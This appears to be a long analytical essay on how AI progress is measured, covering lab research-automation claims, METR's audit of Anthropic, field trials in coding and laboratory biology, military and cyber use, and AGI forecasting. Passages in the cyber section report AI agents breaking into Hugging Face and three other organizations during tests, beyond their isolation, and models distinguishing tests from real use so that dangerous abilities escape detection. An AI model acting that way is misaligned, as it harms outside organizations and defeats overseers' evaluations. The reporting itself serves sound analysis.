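A measure with a threshold can rise this sharply when many tasks are just below it. If Claude could almost lead a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to reclassify them all. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for the ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, notes that other companies could build such an index from their own data, with outside validation. That would allow comparisons, but nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate its 26 percent.

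Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that, "according to our measurements," the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives some of the supporting figures. OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labor. In June, agents had still logged less work than humans. Agents seldom did high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours.

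Most of these figures measure activity, so they belong at the input level with money and compute. A thousand hours of agents' work might produce a discovery or useless code. OpenAI partly accepts this point, saying that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in these figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the public evidence on automated AI research is insufficient for measuring or forecasting it and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies."

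### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine some of this evidence directly. Over eleven weeks ending on October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. A week later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

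METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, although it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

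The data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Epoch's public index did rise at close to its usual rate between GPT-5 and Astra. If METR is right, the public figures missed much of the acceleration at one of the leading companies.

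Outsiders can't easily judge whether METR is right, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR was free to publish its general conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep rivals from learning how to go faster. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make it "harder for others to check METR's work." His reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors and regulators had a strong interest in the same evidence.

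Some of the published evidence is weak. In polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, far more than the doubling METR found in overall progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and people's difficulty in judging such effects accurately.

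METR has been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. It thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR's independence doesn't guarantee that it sees everything. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR staff later said that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

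### Compared with SDI's auditors

GAO, which audited SDI for Congress, had a legal right to examine government programs. Anthropic invited METR in, though no law required it to. But METR reported within a week of finishing, much sooner than GAO's audits of SDI's interceptor tests. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations permanent access like that of its own risk teams.

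The closest precedent for METR's report is the American Physical Society's study of lasers and particle beams. In both cases, outside experts saw confidential material, and the organization they were studying decided what they could publish. The physicists published enough numbers for a critic to correct their text, but METR's report gives readers fewer. They can examine its estimates and the reasons it was allowed to give, but not most of the evidence behind them.

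Premise 2 therefore holds for released models, which outsiders can test far more thoroughly than anyone could test SDI's hardware. It is mostly false for the training compute of recent closed models and for automated research. These gaps affect AGI forecasts more than product comparisons, because forecasts depend on what is driving progress and how much AI has begun to speed it up.

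## From test scores to performance in real use

Even complete access to a developer's records would not settle premise 4, that the quantities people measure bear on the ability at issue, because many of those records are about tests. A benchmark is at best a system measure, for which somebody has picked the tasks, stated the goal and decided what counts as success. A field measure records operational performance, which is how a system does with real users, incomplete information and, in war, an opponent. Either measure is hard to predict from the other. Only a few researchers have measured both, and their results differ greatly between software, laboratory biology and hacking.

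### Code that passes its tests

The most direct comparison comes from grading the same work twice, once with a benchmark's tests and once by human review. SWE-bench Verified checks code repairs with hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

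Maintainers sometimes reject good work. When METR gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its repairs accepted scores 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 points lower than the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs only broke the project's style rules, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

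OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found the opposite fault, tests that were too strict. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked only at problems that models kept failing. METR's maintainers checked rejected repairs for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for one of them.

The trend in test scores would still be usable if the gap between scores and maintainers' approval were constant, since readers could subtract the same amount from every score, but not if the gap were widening. METR found that scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval, but it calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

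The models also had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better. METR suspects that similar gaps affect benchmarks of paid work, such as GDPval-AA (occupational tasks) and UpBench (freelance tasks), but did not study them.

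### Whether developers work faster

A repair that a maintainer would reject can still save time if it is a good start. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured time directly in a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 developers to do 246 tasks in large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

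The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts also expected savings, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. The developers' misjudgment is a good reason to discount surveys in which employees estimate their own gains, including the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff.

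At the time, the best models could solve about half of the SWE-bench Verified problems unaided, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a task horizon of about an hour. The tasks in this trial took two hours on average, but that time isn't directly comparable with the horizon. METR measures horizons by how long a task takes someone new to the project, while the developers in this trial knew their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, extremely well. Much of what the model could do alone was probably quick work for them.

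METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table gives the estimates that METR (2026) published in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

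Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Its main worry is that the trial excluded the people and tasks AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 alone, so the data omitted a time saving of 90 percent. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

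For these reasons METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. This is plausible, but it rests largely on what developers told METR, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge this. Field measurement may get harder as AI improves, because fewer people are willing to work without it for comparison.

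### One company's attempt to double its output

Companies keep records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

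By the simplest count, the company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure the company had chosen, became 2.31 times as high. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

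It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they had AI, so comparing users with non-users would overstate AI's effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If an adopter's output rose 50 percent while the colleagues' rose 10 percent, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 36 percent (1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36).

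Their main estimate by this method is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. This combines a jump of about 12 percent when a developer starts using AI with a further gain that grows with use. Their basic model gives an average increase of 42 percent over the whole period after adoption. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think the stricter methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They may be right, but the estimates still differ by more than a factor of two depending on the method.

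Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. This fits the result of METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old and very large projects. Newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

The extra code had to be reviewed, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Reversals of merged code did not become more common, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although many defects never lead to a reversal. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research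 on programming with AI, cites less reassuring telemetry from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

### From code written to software used

A merged pull request is still some way from a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, through the later stages of development. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

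| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The same people using the same tools would show a gain of 180 percent if measured by commits but 30 percent if measured by releases.

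Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by assuming that each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. Their estimate of how easily one replaces the other, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight (a simplification to show the arithmetic), the output of a stage is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

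where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Start with X and H both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. Doubling X raises Y to 1.21. An unlimited amount of X raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to check, combine and publish the work. Several stages in a row can shrink a very large gain to a small one.

The last stage is finding users. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, new apps appeared faster overall from mid-2025, though the increase varied widely. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. Their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

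These figures are weak evidence about what AI can do by itself, because people still review and release the work. If AI took over those stages too, the limit in the formula would no longer apply. The figures are much better evidence about the economic effect of AI as people use it now, and anyone who predicts transformation from commits or benchmark scores needs to explain how review and release will keep up.

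### Biology on the screen and at the bench

AI scores very high on biology benchmarks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that require both biology and programming, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. It also cites earlier research in which models beat experts at solving problems in virology experiments. These scores make people worry that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

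Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the scores carry over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods, so they had to work out what to do and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

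Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference, and the results are compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. Results on the separate tasks were somewhat more favorable to AI. On growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the group without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times the rate without AI. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

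The participants' conversations with AI suggest why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for a task that required analyzing DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. In both this trial and METR's, people who had to guess the value of AI overestimated it.

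*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study that asked a similar question about work on a computer. On eight sets of digital biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. AI therefore seems to help novices less with hands-on work than with computer tasks. The laboratory result is specific to mid-2025 models and people without training, though, and the paper also cites newer evidence that current models can guide a person accurately through a demanding virology procedure. Better equipment might also close part of the gap. In one test for *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a robot that then successfully assembled DNA.

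### War

Military AI systems often have no public test scores because the Defense Department has no active collection of military benchmarks, and armed forces seldom publish how accurate a system was in combat. The Air Force's trials of F-15s with and without a data link are an example of a useful comparison. A trial of AI in planning or targeting would also need an enemy who was free to respond, and the organizers of the Millennium Challenge exercise allowed this only briefly.

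Without such trials, we have to rely mainly on argument. Lindsay made the most developed case for doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, two years before his essay on AGI. He starts with an economic account in which decisions need data, prediction, judgment and action. Current AI, he argues, automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. A forecasting program can give the probability of rain, but a person's decision to carry an umbrella also depends on how much they mind getting wet. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

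Companies can supply consistent data and clear goals because they operate inside stable institutions. Common technical standards let them collect data in the same form for years, and laws and contracts make other people's behavior fairly predictable. A ride-sharing company has maps, records of past trips and an agreed idea of what a successful trip is. In war, no authority enforces rules, and opponents lie and try to corrupt each other's information. Wars are also rare and unlike one another, so there are few examples to learn from, and people on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

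Lindsay adds that much of the debate about military AI assumes war itself will stay the same. A swarm of AI drones might easily beat a present-day company of soldiers, as a machine gun would beat ancient Greek infantry, but by the time an army has the swarm, its opponents will have changed too. Gray gave a similar warning about the RMA.

Armed forces already use automated sensors and drones, and they have many routine applications for AI in logistics, administration and intelligence. In his view, these work where an organization has made the problem stable and well defined. Test scores should therefore be a better guide to how AI will do in a supply depot than in a headquarters under attack.

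Parts of the argument are out of date. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that AI does badly at long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge, and current models are much better at this. They can also attempt a task without many past examples of it. But the core of the argument still holds, because a better model does not supply reliable information about what an enemy will do next or settle a dispute over the aims of a campaign.

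Buchanan, one of the optimists, is similarly cautious. He told ChinaTalk that competition with China has three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. The United States could win the first and, as with the tank, lose by neglecting the third. He wants to know how quickly a new commercial model can reach the classified systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and how far those agencies will redesign their work around it, as factory owners had to do for electricity. He says the advantage in computing power that export controls protect only gives a country more time, and that having had the lead won't count if the country wastes that time.

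A company that is slow to adopt AI can lose its customers to a faster one, but an army may not discover that it has fallen behind until it fights. Buchanan thinks fear of being outcompeted has to take the place of market pressure, and that senior leaders will have to push for adoption. His model is Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the Navy's nuclear-powered fleet. He also accepts that agencies dealing with life and death should move somewhat more slowly than a startup. Buchanan thinks determined leaders can close much of the gap, while Lindsay thinks much of it comes from the nature of war, so their accounts lead to different advice. Both imply that a country's benchmark results are a poor guide to its military strength.

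### Breaking into computers

The ability AI showed in cyber tests has also appeared outside them. The UK's AISI tested AI on a simulated attack against a computer network. The AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in an early evaluation and in 6 of 10 in a later one. With only ten runs each time, the difference could easily be chance, and it matters more that AI could complete the attack at all. AISI also estimates task horizons for cyber work, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) showed them growing faster than their earlier trend.

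Simulations like this are open to the same doubt as other benchmarks, because their designers know there is a way in, and a real network may not have one. But AI agents have also broken into real networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber test. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests that had been set up incorrectly.

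Nobody had asked for these intrusions. They were failures of control, but they are also evidence of ability in real use, because the systems' owners had not designed them as exercises. Deliberate misuse had begun earlier. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI companies' security analyses showed malicious actors, some linked to states, using AI to help with cyber operations.

The incidents show that AI can enter some real systems, but not how many or how often it succeeds, because break-ins come to light when they work and failed attempts may leave no public trace. Hugging Face and the three organizations were also not enemy armed forces on alert. Still, the incidents show that cyber scores have some meaning outside the test.

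Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. The studies of software and biology mostly found that models achieved less in real use than their scores suggested, but a low score on a dangerous ability does not by itself show that a model lacks it.

### Where scores carry over

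Lindsay based his argument about war on eight conditions that favor automation, a list he borrowed from economist Erik Brynjolfsson and computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Five of them help explain the pattern across all these fields. The last column gives Lindsay's view of war, and the other columns apply the same conditions to the software and biology studies and the cyber cases.

| Condition | Software repair | Laboratory biology | Computer intrusion | War |
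|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal and feedback | Mostly: tests give quick answers, maintainers want more | Clear goal, but results can take days | Yes: the attacker gets in or does not | No: goals are vague, disputed and changing |
| Many past examples | Yes: public code | Written methods, few records of handwork | Yes: published flaws and code | Few wars, each unusual |
| Tolerance for error | Yes, if someone reviews the work | Yes: participants could try again | Usually: a failed attempt costs the attacker little | Varies, and low in nuclear operations |
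| Slow change | Mostly | Yes | Partly: defenders repair flaws | No: both sides keep adapting |
| No physical skill | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The table explains biology fairly well, since novices gained most on the tasks they could do at a computer. It also suggests that an opponent does not by itself prevent test scores from carrying over to real use. Buchanan describes cyber operations as a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders, yet AI has succeeded there. One likely reason is that attackers and defenders share the same software and networks, which behave much more regularly than an army under fire. This is consistent with Lindsay's theory, which expects military AI to work best in more institutionalized settings. He also lists espionage and subversion, which exploit institutions that both sides share, among the forms of conflict that have become more common in a connected world.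 The cyber cases therefore count against a general claim that AI fails in conflict, but not against his claim about battle.

Software meets nearly all of these conditions, so they do not explain why a gain of 180 percent in commits became 30 percent in releases. The gain shrank because other people have to accept the work. A maintainer has to approve a repair, a team has to decide to release it, and users have to want it. An intruder needs nobody's approval, and one success can make up for many failures. Most work in companies, governments and armed forces is more like releasing software than breaking into a system. So is research, though a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI controls more of the stages and can drop some of the reviews.

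Field evidence is also always somewhat out of date. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. The company records that He and colleagues studied end in April 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Skeptics who cite METR's 19 percent slowdown are relying on a result from early-2025 tools, and METR no longer believes the figure describes current ones. Forecasters who say that newer models have closed the gap may be right, but researchers mostly haven't yet run the trials that would show it.

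## From a trend line to a forecast of AGI

Forecasters extend a trend in test results and name a year, without waiting for field trials. Premise 3 is that the trends have been regular enough for this to work, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts. The checks cover task horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue, as well as a few AGI predictions whose deadlines have passed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has not arrived. Their review, published by RAND, summarizes other people's research. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

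### How earlier forecasts turned out

Growth after March 2025 was faster than the seven-month doubling time METR published that month. Ge and colleagues also quote METR's forecast that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The table shows when the 50 percent horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours at each of METR's three doubling times. The dates are calculated from METR's figures.

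| Doubling time | Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour, February 2025) | Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | June 2029 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | October 2027 | June 2027 |
| 89 days | December 2026 | January 2027 |

A forecaster in early 2025 who correctly assumed that growth would stay exponential could still have been off by two and a half years about when the horizon would reach a month. Another year of data cut the spread to 15 months, mostly because fewer doublings remained. METR can't yet check any of these dates because it has almost no tasks longer than 16 hours.

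AI 2027, the scenario that Lindsay criticized, was too fast in its predictions for 2025. Eli Lifland, who cowrote it, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his coauthors had chosen a detailed story even though it was less likely to come true than a vague one, because it gave people specific claims to examine. He also said the timeline was close to the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario put two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen in about May 2028.

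That 65 percent combines very different grades. Company revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts. The grade for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work, was only 17 percent, mainly because the graders had changed their minds about the starting point. When AI Futures Project published the scenario, it put uplift in early 2025 too high. METR's field trial later exposed this mistake, which no benchmark would have revealed, by finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. AI Futures Project thought that by late 2025 uplift had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

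The same people made the forecast and graded it, as O'Hanlon did with his predictions about military technology. But their predictions were precise enough to be proved wrong, and they published an unflattering grade.

Their estimates of the date have moved both ways. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. His median date for an "Automated Coder" then went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its next update, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and said it was more confident in them. Its original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would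 need, so it was not independent of METR's trend.

Other forecasters have also missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a group whose forecasts for 2025 overshot, though its author doubted that the group should change its views much. Some individual predictions were further off, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. Neither happened. The review also rated Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false," but found it hard to grade because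 AI is much better at some things than others.

Experts seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. After a shift that large, either the 2020 forecast or the current one is probably badly wrong.

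Premise 3 holds for the direction of progress but only loosely for its speed. METR's trend underestimated a year's growth in the horizon by a factor of about three, and AI 2027 overestimated the general pace by a factor of about one and a half. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, but they rate predictions of a particular year as weak. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how often they come true.

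The trend also depends partly on people believing in it. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," because every manufacturer knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace. AI forecasts similarly attract investment, which buys the compute that keeps the trend going. Sarma and colleagues warn that the boldest forecasts often come from the companies investing the most, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. Private money has been plentiful, but a forecaster who extends the compute trend is also assuming that investors will keep paying for it.

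### What the line has to reach

Even a perfect trend line can't give a date for AGI unless forecasters know what level it has to reach. Sarma and colleagues collect the definitions of AGI and related ideas that forecasters use. The table lists five of them and the main question each leaves open.

| Definition | What AI has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Do most economically valuable work at or above human level | Which work counts, and how much is "most" |
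| High-level machine intelligence | Do most human professions as well as a typical worker | Whether a profession means its tasks or the whole job |
| Top-expert AI | Match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | How to test rare kinds of expertise |
| Psychometric score | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability | Whether a high average can hide a missing ability |
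| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Nearly everything until after the event |

The choice of endpoint can move a forecast by decades. Drawing on the same knowledge of AI, the researchers surveyed in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence at 2047 but the full automation of labor at 2116. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. FRI's experts used a stricter standard, under which AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Their median was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. These groups differ in more than their definitions, but a forecaster extending a single trend would still need a different endpoint for each definition.

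Dates also differ because forecasters are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from its measurable effects on the economy or national security. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Proponents of SDI and the RMA promised effects on war. A forecast that AGI will exist in a laboratory is a smaller claim and so easier to believe, but it doesn't address doubts that AI will transform the armed forces.

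GPT-6 Astra was a test of whether the field would recognize AGI. ARC Prize did not call it AGI despite its scores on ARC-AGI-3, and Expansión reported in September 2026 that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, disputed that it was AGI. Both sides of such a dispute can accept the same scores, so another benchmark result would not settle it. They disagree about whether learning a game quickly is evidence that a system can do a job, and nobody had agreed beforehand on how much work Astra would have to do to count as AGI.

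Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offer a definition of AGI that does have an endpoint. It is based on a theory of human cognition and scores systems out of 100. GPT-4 got 27 and GPT-5 got 57. If scores kept rising at that rate, 30 points in 29 months, they would reach 100 in early 2029. This is a poor forecast, because two points can't show whether the trend is a straight line. The score is also an average that includes abilities such as long-term memory, in which current systems are very weak. If the last few abilities are much harder than the rest, the average could climb quickly to 80 and then stay there for years. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that AI that beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it.

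Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a claim that people can check and puts the chance of it coming true at about 6 percent. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and intermediate milestones. In September 2026, Anthropic's own index showed no area of its research at full autonomy, which gives some idea of the remaining distance.

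Without such milestones, forecasters can explain away a missed deadline. Cole Donovan argues in Tech Policy Press that by the time a promised superintelligence fails to appear, governments and companies may already have moved money away from clean energy and education to pay for it. This is a political objection to acting on the forecast and doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Agreeing on benchmark trends would not make people agree on dates for AGI either. Epoch AI notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But someone can expect equally fast gains and still expect AGI much later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. A skeptic of this kind accepts premise 3 but rejects premise 4.

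### Aschenbrenner's assumptions

Aschenbrenner avoided part of this problem by naming a specific job that AI would be able to do, but his forecast still depends on several assumptions about what compute will achieve. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a Lawfare reply to Aschenbrenner, Kannegieter (2024) calls four of them leaps of faith. Later results have weakened some of these objections much more than others.

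- **GPT-4 is about as smart as a bright high schooler.** Kannegieter replies that high schoolers can drive, multiply long numbers and deal with customers, none of which GPT-4 could do reliably. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few high schoolers can. If people and models have such different strengths, they do not belong on one scale, and another jump in compute need not turn a high schooler into a graduate student. This objection does not depend on how good the latest model is, and it still stands.
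- **Models can reason.** Kannegieter doubted this, citing the original ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024 and people averaged 84. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5. Kannegieter had argued that such puzzles measure what matters for AGI, so by his own standard the result is important evidence against him.
- **Training data will not run out.** He cited a median estimate of 2028 for the exhaustion of good public text, and argued that nobody knew how to make artificial data that represented the real world. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs less text. But he also noted that most tasks lack the clear win or loss that makes a game like Go easy to learn from. That fits the evidence that AI has improved fastest on work a computer can mark.
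- **Researchers will stop models from making things up.** Kannegieter compares an unreliable model to a self-driving car that is right 90 percent of the time. An AI researcher that built new work on its own inventions would soon be useless. Models have become more reliable, but Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was still nearly eleven times shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

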